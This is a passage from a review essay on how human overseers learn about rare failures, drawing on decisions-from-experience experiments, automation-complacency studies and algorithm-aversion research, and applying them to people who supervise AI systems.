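The simplest explanation is that many people never see the rare outcome. Hertwig and colleagues' participants pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds predict. These samples also affected their choices. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 people who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

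People stop early even though another press takes only a few seconds. Hertwig (2012), in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*, suggests that they do so because small samples make the choice look easy. In one study he reviews, the true averages of the two options typically differed by 0.125, while the averages that people saw differed by 2. An overseer comparing two AI tools after a week with each could likewise see a clear winner when the tools hardly differ.

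A separate explanation is that recency affects choices as well as beliefs. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the second half of each person's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%. Hertwig describes a model in which people keep a running estimate of what an option is worth and update it after every draw:

*A*ₜ = (1 − *w*ₜ) × *A*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ × *x*ₜ, with *w*ₜ = (1/*t*)^φ

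Here *A*ₜ is the estimate after draw *t*, *x*ₜ is the latest outcome, and φ controls how much recent outcomes count. If φ is 1, the estimate is the plain average. Suppose the loss of 20 comes on the tenth draw, after nine clean ones. The average loss is then 2, and it takes 11 more clean draws to fall below 1. If φ is 0.5, the estimated loss jumps to 6.3 but falls below 1 after only six more clean draws. Giving recent outcomes more weight therefore makes people react more sharply to a loss and get over it sooner.

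The evidence for recency is mixed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) found it only in experiments where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. That may be because people stop when one button has just had a good run. Their choice would then match their latest draws even if they gave every draw the same weight. An overseer who stops requiring approvals after a good week would likewise appear to favor recent results, even if they weighed all results equally.

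Erev prefers a third account, in which people look for past moments that resemble the present one and choose what worked best then. He gives the example of a button that has paid −1, −1, −1, +2 three times in a row and then −1 three more times. It has averaged −0.4, while the other button always pays 0. Most people would still press it next, because a +2 has followed every earlier run of three −1s. This is a clever strategy if the sequence really has a pattern, but if it is random, they are relying on a very small sample, three of the fifteen past cases.

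### What remains when people have seen enough

If unseen losses fully explained the gap, it would disappear once people's samples matched the true odds. Wulff and colleagues tested this with data from more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. When people could stop sampling whenever they liked, they missed at least one possible outcome in about a third of trials. In those trials, they typically picked the option with the better average in their own sample 89% of the time, so they were not choosing carelessly. When people had seen every outcome, the figure was 66%.

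The gap between description and experience was 9.7 percentage points overall. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and almost zero when both options were gambles. In studies that reduced or removed sampling error, the gap averaged 14.8 points, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Most of those studies included a sure amount, so it is probably fairer to compare their average with the 20 points than with the overall figure. By that rough comparison, about three-quarters of the gap remained after sampling error was reduced or removed.

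That is a lot, given that Wulff and colleagues consider small samples the largest cause of the gap. The comparison is crude, because the studies used different gambles and some of their methods had side effects. For example, some researchers described one participant's sample to a second participant, so that both had the same information. But if the first had never seen the prize of 32, the second was choosing between a certain 0 and a certain 3, so the two naturally agreed.

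Other evidence also suggests that part of the gap remains even when people see larger or more representative samples. When researchers in one study that Hertwig reviews raised the payoffs tenfold, people sampled 33 times instead of 11, and the gap fell from 27 to 13 points. When they made people sample 100 times, it was still 17 points. Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials where the frequencies people had seen happened to be within a tenth of the true odds, and found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) likewise found that the gap persisted when people had seen every outcome.

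It is less clear that people mentally give rare events less weight than their observed frequency warrants. Wulff and colleagues collected analyses that tried to estimate this weighting directly, and 12 found underweighting while 14 found overweighting. "Underweighting" is therefore safer as a description of people's choices than of their mental processes.

### Expecting the loss and taking the gamble anyway

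People can choose as if a rare loss won't happen even when they overestimate its probability. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) had 24 students choose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20. After each of the last 50 choices, the students also estimated the chance that the gamble would lose 20 points on the next round. Their average estimate was 27%. At that rate the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points per round, well above the sure loss of 3, but they took it 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of the loss and still chose as if it were rarer than it was.

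All the students saw the same sequence, and only five of its 15 losses fell in the last 50 rounds. The gamble was therefore the better choice in those rounds, losing 2 points on average. However, Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern in a second experiment that drew outcomes at random for 40 students over 400 rounds. Those students estimated the 15% chance of a loss at 22% and took the gamble 81% of the time.

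Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated the task with 412 participants. They got the same averages but concluded that most people's choices did follow from their beliefs. People mistakenly believed that the losses came in a pattern. In the two larger experiments, 83% of participants were less likely to take the gamble on rounds when they gave a higher estimate of the chance of a loss.

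For example, suppose a participant thinks the chance of a loss is 10% on four rounds out of five, and 95% on the fifth, when a loss feels due. The gamble's expected loss is 2 on the first four rounds, so they take it, and 19 on the fifth, so they play safe. Their average estimate is 27% and they gamble 80% of the time, matching the figures Barron and Yechiam found. Their choices are consistent with their estimates, even though they can't tell when a loss is coming.

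Szollosi and colleagues also found that people remembered the losses fairly well. Participants who had seen 18 losses recalled about 15 on average. Paying people for accurate estimates brought those estimates closer to 15%, but it didn't make them more careful. In the largest experiment, people paid for both their estimates and their choices took the gamble more often than people paid only for their choices.

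Making an overseer's reliability belief more accurate could therefore backfire. If a programmer thinks that an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of four, and the true figure is one in seven, then correcting the programmer removes a reason for caution. The programmer may instead need to be less confident about telling which tasks are safe to approve without close review. By contrast, an overseer who has never seen a severe failure and thinks one is almost impossible needs to be told that a clean record is weak evidence. Approval rates alone aren't enough to tell these two overseers apart.

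In other cases, people's choices may not match their beliefs about the risk. The running-estimate model doesn't include probabilities, so a person could choose as it describes while knowing exactly how often each outcome occurs. In Barron and Yechiam's first experiment, people thought another loss was less likely just after they had one, but they also became somewhat less willing to take the gamble. Barron and Yechiam also report that right after a suicide bombing, people believed the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

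### Caution that comes late

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, recruited 110 people online for four tasks of 100 trials. In one task, one button always gave 0 points, while the other gained 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10. The gamble loses slightly on average, but people took it 71% of the time. They were less likely to repeat it immediately after losing (67%) than after winning (78%). They were most willing to take it three trials after a loss, then grew more cautious again as more trials passed. Recency alone can't explain this return of caution, because it would make people most careful right after a loss and then gradually more relaxed.

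In this wavy recency effect, caution peaks 11 to 16 trials after the rare event, according to Erev. He explains the wave by the number of similar cases people can draw on. Suppose someone has reached trial 64 of this task and looks for earlier moments with the same last three outcomes. If those outcomes were all gains, there are about 44 such moments. If one was a loss, there are fewer than five, and a gain probably followed every one of them. The gamble therefore looks good about 60% of the time when one of the last three outcomes was a loss, compared with just under 50% after three gains.

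Szollosi and colleagues found a wave in people's estimates as well as their choices, which fits the idea that people think another loss is not yet due. About 23% of participants gave steady estimates with no sign of a pattern, so the average curve doesn't describe everyone. The curve doesn't describe the two small language models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, either. The models also favoured the gamble, but they reacted strongly to a loss on the next trial and hardly at all after that.

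Caution on this schedule would be badly timed for someone supervising an AI system. If a faulty update causes a failure, the same failure may well happen again within a few tasks, just when people in these experiments were least careful. If failures are independent and as rare as System B's, there is no reason to be more careful a dozen tasks later than at any other time. But it is uncertain whether one loss in a thousand would produce a wave at all. People in the experiments met a loss every ten trials or so, and because people tend to remember extreme outcomes, they might keep a single disaster in mind for much longer.

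### Small charges and rare penalties

An organisation can also try to change the choice directly by penalising careless behaviour. Erev points out that people's answers about described gambles suggest using rare, severe penalties. A fine of 5,000 for one violation in a thousand should then deter people more than a certain fine of 5. But the rare fine would probably deter people less when they learn from experience. Someone who breaks the rule 500 times has a 61% chance of never receiving the large fine, and may soon act as if it didn't exist.

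*Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) examines technology that charges people for reckless acts. In its two preregistered experiments, people learned from experience to choose among three options. In the first experiment, safe choices paid best on average, and the researchers taxed the more attractive of two risky options. A moderate tax made people's choices safer, but too high a tax made them less safe, possibly because a heavy tax on one risky option leads people to switch to the other.

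A team that wants programmers to read an agent's commands before approving them might therefore do better to impose a small, certain penalty for every skipped check than a harsh one after a disaster. But if the penalty applied to only one agent, people might switch to another with fewer safeguards. Both suggestions go well beyond the laboratory evidence.

### From buttons to AI systems

*The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski, 2023) describes the usual laboratory task, in which people repeatedly choose between two options and receive numbers as feedback, as a simplification. Some of what the task leaves out would probably make an overseer's errors worse. Hertwig and colleagues counted an outcome as rare if it happened up to 20% of the time, while a severe AI failure may happen once in thousands of tasks. Wulff and colleagues found that, in choices between a gamble and a sure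 amount, the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When failures are as rare as one in thousands, unseen losses should matter even more than they did in the laboratory.

Deciding whether to check an AI's work also resembles a choice between a sure loss and a gamble, where the gap was largest. A check takes a few minutes every time, while skipping it risks missing a failure. Choosing between two systems that can both fail is more like choosing between two gambles, where Wulff and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Underweighting rare failures may therefore affect whether an overseer checks the work more than which system they choose.

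Feedback is much worse outside the laboratory. In an experiment, pressing a button immediately shows a numerical result, and many experiments also show what the other button would have paid. An overseer who lets an agent's work stand may never notice a failure, and one who blocks a command usually won't find out whether it would have done harm. A student who has lost 20 points knows exactly how many points the gamble can lose, but an overseer can't tell from a clean record how bad a failure would be.

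The buttons also had fixed odds, which made the search for patterns pointless. An AI system may fail mostly on certain tasks, and a programmer who notices which ones can check those more carefully. The experiments can't show how well overseers tell real patterns from imaginary ones. But Erev's participants knew the odds of losing 20 and still began choosing the gamble more often within a few trials. This suggests that knowing the odds is not enough to keep people cautious, and that developers can't rely on a written warning alone when people's own experience has been safe.

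## Operators of simulated plants and cockpits

For decades, researchers who study industrial plants and aircraft have measured how operators monitor automation, usually in simulators. The button experiments did not measure monitoring, because their participants had nothing to watch between choices. In the simulator studies, participants run a process for half an hour or more while automation handles part of it, and the experimenters decide when the automation fails. Many of these studies also collect trust ratings, so they can show how trust, reliance and monitoring vary together.

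### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The plant pumped raw liquid past a heater, recirculating it if it stayed too cool and discarding it if it got too hot. Operators could run the pumps and heater by hand or switch them to automatic control. Occasionally a pump developed a fault and delivered more or less liquid than it was set to. Operators rated their trust as they worked, and the simulator logged which controls they left on automatic. The experiment therefore measured trust and reliance, but not operators' beliefs about the failure rate.

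Trust dropped when a fault appeared and then recovered, though not at once. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of both passing and lasting faults spread over several trials. The regression model for this makes trust in each trial depend partly on trust in the one before. In simplified form:

Trustₜ = *a* × Trustₜ₋₁ + *b* × Performanceₜ − *c* × Faultₜ

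Performance is the share of the liquid that the plant processed successfully in trial *t*, and the fault term is the size of the pump's error. The researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from the ratings. Suppose that *a* is 0.6 and that a fault lowers trust by 2 points on a ten-point scale. If the fault lasts one trial, trust is still down 1.2 points one trial later, 0.7 after two trials and 0.3 after four. If the fault is permanent, trust settles 5 points lower than it would have without the fault.

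In this equation, a fault of double the size lowers trust as much in total as two ordinary faults, so severity and frequency trade off as they do in an expected loss. But the fault term measures how far the pump strayed, not how much harm it did. Muir and Moray (1996), who used a similar plant, found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even if the plant's output didn't suffer. This can be sensible, since a harmless fault may be a sign of a harmful one to come. But it makes trust ratings a poor guide to how people weigh severity, because a harmless slip and one that ruins a batch can both lower the rating. And if a system works perfectly until it fails badly, as System B does, its operators see no small faults to react to.

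In Muir and Moray's simulated plant, operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. In Lee's experiments, a model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. These experiments are an early source of the idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence. Lee also found that operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust.

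The initial basis of trust is less clear. Muir and Moray concluded that trust rests first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022), Long, Lee and colleagues count this as a failed replication and call for more attempts.

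### Watching the engines

A second group of experiments, set in a simulated cockpit, tested whether people notice when automation fails, whereas the pasteurisation experiments mainly tested whether operators would use it. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults keep a drifting target centred with a joystick and keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge, signalling a malfunction. If the automation caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

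The automation's reliability was constant for some participants. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed, but also to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

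In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 participants over four half-hour sessions. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82% of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33%. The difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently under either condition, so hard-to-read gauges can't explain the poor results.

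People whose automation had constant reliability caught so few of the malfunctions it missed that better automation could make the whole system perform worse. When the automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions and the person caught a third of the rest, together they caught about 92%. The variable automation caught only 72% on average, but the person caught 82% of the rest, which brought the total to about 95%.

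In the 1992 data, the two constant groups did not differ significantly, although one had seven failures to catch every ten minutes and the other had two. If people adjusted their monitoring to the failure rate they experienced, the first group should have watched more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter more than the rate, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form commit early to a view of it and stop examining it. However, the groups were small, so a modest effect of the failure rate could have gone unnoticed.

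At the end of the last session, the experimenters switched the automation off for 20 minutes without warning. Participants whose automation had kept a constant level of reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than participants whose automation had varied in reliability. People may have needed more than a few failures to change a habit they had built over 100 minutes.

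### One failure in a long session

Automation that misses two malfunctions every ten minutes is far less reliable than anything an airline would install. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once in half an hour. Fewer people caught the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Because each session had only one failure, the study measured the share of people who caught it, not each person's detection rate, and the small sample makes that share imprecise.

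Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies that included a single failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, trust increased and monitoring got worse. Monitoring also declined with experience and was poorest when the displays were mentally demanding to check. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse monitors overall.

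These results are consistent with the explanation that a good record raises trust and that high trust reduces monitoring. But greater reliability also makes failures rarer, and people tend to miss rare targets even when they have no automation to trust. This is called the prevalence effect and is well known from baggage screening. Bailey and Scerbo's findings don't separate the two explanations. Lowering an overseer's trust would help with failures missed because of high trust, but might not help with those missed because they are rare.

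One early failure can have a lasting effect on how people check an automated system's output. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), had 88 engineering students look after a spacecraft's life-support system with help from a program that diagnosed faults. Before accepting a diagnosis, students could verify it by clicking through the raw data. Half the students saw the program give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Every student then saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

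| | Earlier failure | No earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the necessary data checked during the longer run | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | 2 of 44 | 9 of 44 |

The early failure cut trust sharply, and trust was still down after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. The students who had seen the failure also checked more throughout the session, which lasted about two hours. They still checked more after twenty successes, although the belief-adjustment model predicts that a run of successes will soon erase the effect of a failure. Other researchers have deliberately exposed operators to automation failures during training to produce the same effect.

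Students who had seen no failure did not accept the final, wrong diagnosis more often after a longer run of correct ones. Six of 22 accepted it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 after twenty. The difference is too small to suggest that the longer record helped. But if carelessness grows steadily with every success, as the researchers expected, more students should have erred after twenty. All the students had received a warning to check every diagnosis, which may have limited their carelessness.

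### Fitting a curve to trust

The regression from the pasteurisation plant describes trust from trial to trial but doesn't start from any account of how people should learn. Guo and Yang took such an account as their starting point in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). They use the same Beta distribution as the rational observer in the Beta-binomial model, but allow successes and failures to carry different weights. If α and β describe the person's current state, then

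- a success adds *w*ₛ to α
- a failure adds *w*ᶠ to β
- predicted trust is α/(α + β)

A rational observer would give both weights the value 1. Guo and Yang instead estimate each person's weights and starting values from that person's trust ratings. They designed the model to fit three findings from earlier experiments: a person's current trust depends on their trust a moment earlier, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that they tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four drones on a simulated surveillance mission. Its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.072.

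Suppose someone starts at α = 8 and β = 2, for a trust of 0.8. If a failure counts the same as a success, one failure lowers trust to 0.73, and four successes restore it to 0.8. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, one failure lowers trust to 0.62, and it takes twelve successes to recover.

In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, students saw a program make twenty correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one, after which they rated their trust in it slightly lower than at the start. If their trust began at 0.8, a failure in the model would have to weigh more than five times as much as a success to produce this result. This resembles algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

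The Beta model adds the same *w*ᶠ to β whether the drone misreads a shadow or crashes into a house, whereas the earlier regression included the severity of the fault. The Beta model also does not account for the order of events, although people tend to give recent ones extra weight.

People also differ a great deal in how their trust changes, and Guo and Yang found three types. Bayesian decision makers update their trust roughly as the model predicts, oscillators swing widely between high and low trust, and disbelievers trust the automation very little throughout. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people who searched drone photographs for threats at 100 sites while steering a target with a joystick. At each site, an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", and participants could accept its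 answer or switch displays to check the photographs themselves, which took time away from steering. They then learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without looking. They also tended to score high on neuroticism and to expect little of the technology, while oscillators tended to be more extraverted and cheerful. A rule based on seven such traits predicted people's types with 70% accuracy. An average trust curve can therefore hide large differences in how strongly people react to a failure.

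The set-up of this experiment also shows how a single reliability figure can mislead. Each participant worked with a detector whose overall accuracy was between 62% and 70%:

| Overall accuracy | Sites with a threat | "Danger" was correct | "Clear" was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 of 100 | 8 of 44 times | 2 of 56 times |
| 70% | 50 of 100 | 40 of 60 times | 10 of 40 times |

Both detectors missed a fifth of the threats, but threats were five times as common with the more accurate detector. Someone who accepted every "Clear" would therefore have missed ten threats with that detector and only two with the less accurate one. If a missed threat is far worse than a false alarm, overall accuracy is the wrong measure for an overseer to track. The experiment counted misses and false alarms equally as errors, so it can't show whether people would have noticed this if misses had mattered more.

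### Is a missed failure a sign of complacency?

Parasuraman and colleagues put "complacency" in quotation marks in the title of their 1993 paper, and researchers have argued about the word ever since. It came from aviation, where NASA's coding manual for incident reports defined complacency as self-satisfaction that can lead to a lapse in vigilance because of an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". On that definition, a complacent pilot holds a false belief. But the engine experiments measured missed failures, and someone can miss a failure without holding a false belief.

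Neville Moray, who co-wrote the pasteurisation studies, raised this objection with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and again on his own in 2003. A person with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss things on the others. Moray argued that researchers can't call an operator complacent until they have worked out how often the operator should look and shown that the operator looks less often.

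In the engine task, a failure stayed on the gauges for ten seconds. A person who glanced at them every 30 seconds and recognised every failure they saw would catch a third of the failures, which is about what the group whose automation had constant reliability achieved. Glancing every 12 seconds would catch 83%, close to the figure for the group with variable reliability. How often people looked at the gauges could therefore explain the difference between the groups.

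Whether 30 seconds is too long between glances depends on how much worse it is to miss a failure than to take a glance. At 87.5% reliability, there are two failures to catch in 600 seconds, so a glance has about a 1 in 30 chance of finding one and is worth taking only if missing a failure is more than 30 times as bad as taking a glance. At 56.25% reliability, there are seven failures to catch, and the threshold falls to about nine times. Above 30 times, the best plan at either level is to look every ten seconds, since a second glance within ten seconds would mostly find the same failures. Below nine times, the best plan at either level is not to look at all. The experimenters had told participants to focus on the other tasks, so it is hard to say that those who looked every 30 seconds had made a mistake.

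*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also concludes that the best monitoring strategy should be the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others. Over time, though, these people's monitoring became more efficient, which is good evidence that they weren't becoming complacent. It is weaker evidence that they monitored enough, because monitoring can improve and still fall short of what the task requires.

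In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency mainly as a matter of attention, an account that doesn't depend on false beliefs. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, attention drifts towards the manual tasks, which suffer visibly if neglected. This happens to experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. The same account covers automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The strength of either effect depends on the person, the workload and the automation.

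Reichenbach and colleagues describe how a habit of skipping checks could reinforce itself. When a person skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one feels safer. The more reliable the system, the longer this can go on before a failure interrupts it. This can happen even if the person judges the failure rate correctly. If this is how complacency develops, telling overseers the true rate may do little to restore their attention.

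Moray's objection seems to require counting glances, but that would still leave some errors unexplained. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, eleven students accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked all the data they needed. The other five had opened every display that would have revealed the mistake, but four of them seem to have looked without properly taking in what they saw, which a log of their clicks would not have shown.

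### When reliability slips

An AI system's reliability can fall unannounced after its developer updates it or its users start giving it harder tasks, leaving the overseer to notice the change from its errors alone. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each scenario, participants first learned how reliable the aid normally was, either 75% or 90%. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points for the next 100 trials, and participants pressed a button if they judged that it had got worse. This is one of the few experiments here that directly measured beliefs about the system.

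The curves that Tan and colleagues fitted to these reports give the following chances that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end:

| Actual fall in reliability | From 75% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People had an even chance of reporting a fall from 90% when it was 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points for a fall from 75%. Statistically, a fall from 90% should be easier to spot than an equal fall from 75%, because the count of errors fluctuates less when errors are rarer. Over 100 trials, a 5-point fall raises the expected errors from 10 to 15 in the first case and from 25 to 30 in the second. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance. After such a record, people were also much less likely to report a decline that hadn't happened (top row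 of the table), so they seem to have demanded stronger evidence rather than stopped paying attention.

After 20 trials, the fitted chance that a participant had reported a 10-point fall in reliability was only about 14% at either starting level. The slow response is understandable, because a fall from 90% to 80% means an average of four errors in 20 trials instead of two.

Trust ratings seem to follow gradual changes in reliability even less well. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which the automation's reliability rose or fell from block to block and participants got immediate feedback on their performance. The starting reliability affected their trust, but trust did not follow the later changes, although participants' accuracy did. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* uses earlier results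 to predict that if people first use automation when it is unreliable, their trust will fall even while it improves. If a developer releases a poor early version, users may therefore distrust its better replacement.

All these changes involved errors that people saw every few trials. If severe failures became ten times as common but were still as rare as System B's, an overseer could watch hundreds of tasks closely without seeing one, and so miss the decline.

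## Forecasting algorithms and AI assistants that make visible errors

In some of the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, people who watched an algorithm make mistakes stopped using it, even though its mistakes were smaller than their own. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that overseers play down a machine's failures.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data, such as test scores and essay quality, to predict the percentile rank of real business students among their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same ranks from the same data. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, another made 15 predictions of their own and saw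 how they had done, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the true rank.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. In two of the four, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model and a human make forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the people least likely to choose it. In one experiment the alternative to the model was another person's predictions, and participants were again less likely to choose the model after seeing it err, so pride in their own judgment can't be the whole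 explanation. However, people did seem more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was someone else's predictions rather than their own.

These choices measure reliance, but Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among people who had not seen it make forecasts and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing human errors lowered confidence in the human forecaster in only one of the four experiments. People who had seen the model make forecasts were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most bet on the human.

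Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The instructions had described the model as sophisticated, but its predictions in the paid round were off by 22 percentiles on average. If the true percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 gives an average error of 25, so the model was only slightly better than that. But the participants' own predictions were off by about 27, so abandoning the model for them was a mistake. The mistake cost them little, since the model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own predictions $1.38.

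Later studies found limits to algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is consistent with the 2015 results, in which participants who had not yet seen the model err were also more confident in it than in the human. People seem to expect a lot from algorithms at first and become averse to them after seeing errors.

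### Slow updates and sudden switches

This seems hard to reconcile with Biswas and colleagues' finding that people revise their beliefs about an AI at about half the rational rate. The 240 participants each did ten trials of three tasks, 7,200 trials in all, with an AI that was right 30% of the time in grammar checking, 60% in travel planning and 90% in answering questions about images. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

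The more firmly a rational observer holds a belief about an AI's reliability, the less one new result should change it. Biswas and colleagues measured how firmly people held their beliefs by asking them before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what if it were wrong. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and expects to move to 68% after a right answer or 48% after a wrong one. In the Beta-binomial model, that 20-point gap means their initial belief carries as much weight as four imaginary trials, so one real trial makes up a fifth of the evidence. If the AI then fails, this person should drop to 48%. At the measured rate of 0.52 times the rational change, they would drop only to about 54%.

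The estimated rate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 no matter how the researchers handled inconsistent answers. Part of the shortfall may still be an artefact, because the benchmark comes from people's rough guesses about their own future beliefs, and random error in a predictor tends to pull a fitted slope towards zero.

Even someone who learns this slowly can turn against an algorithm quickly. In the Beta-binomial model, each outcome shifts the observer's belief in proportion to the gap between what happened and what they expected. An observer who expects the algorithm to be right 80% of the time therefore shifts four times as far after a failure as after a success. Slower learning shrinks both shifts by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. High expectations alone therefore make failures count for more than successes.

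The participants in 2015 also saw many failures. The model came within 5 percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, so it would miss about 12 times in a typical run of 15 predictions. After 3 hits and 12 misses, the person above, who starts at 60% with a prior worth four trials, would be at 28% if they updated rationally and at 44% if they moved at half the rational rate. Either estimate would be low enough to make them switch to their own forecasts if they thought they could hit the target half the time. The choice covered all ten paid predictions at once, so a moderate change in belief could switch all ten. This calculation is only an illustration, because people in the first experiment learned the pay rule after watching the predictions and may not have been counting hits at all.

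*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a similar mixture of inertia and sharp movement in people's beliefs about age. Its 377 participants judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. Participants who were already nearly certain hardly changed their beliefs when the AI agreed with them, but when it disagreed they changed them more than participants who had been unsure. These beliefs were not about the AI's reliability, so the parallel is loose, but an overseer who was nearly certain that a system was reliable might likewise ignore each new success and react strongly to a failure.

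High expectations may also explain part of the difference between algorithms and people in the 2015 experiments. Participants started with more confidence in the model, so their confidence in it could drop further. Testing whether people also hold machines to a harsher standard would require giving a machine and a person the same record.

### What carries over to the next task

The carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found, 3 to 4 points for every 10, can put people far apart at the start of a new task. Suppose two people had learned the AI's true accuracy, one in grammar checking and one in answering image questions. Their estimates would differ by 60 points, and they would begin travel planning 18 to 26 points apart, although the AI was equally good at planning for both. People carried over their impression of the AI even where it was wrong. Once the researchers accounted for a person's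 last belief, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task did not help predict that person's starting estimate in the next.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as rational, which seems too strict. If the same system does both jobs, poor grammar checking may well be a sign of poor planning, and how much to carry over depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated. Carrying anything over was unhelpful in this experiment because each participant saw each of the three accuracy levels once, so high accuracy on one task was, if anything, a sign that the next would be worse. An overseer who has watched an agent edit hundreds of files correctly has a harder judgment to make, because that record is probably some evidence of whether the agent can be trusted to change a database unsupervised, but the overseer doesn't know how much.

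Participants let the AI answer for them more often when they thought it was more accurate, so an impression from one task could change how much they relied on it in the next.

### Confident mistakes

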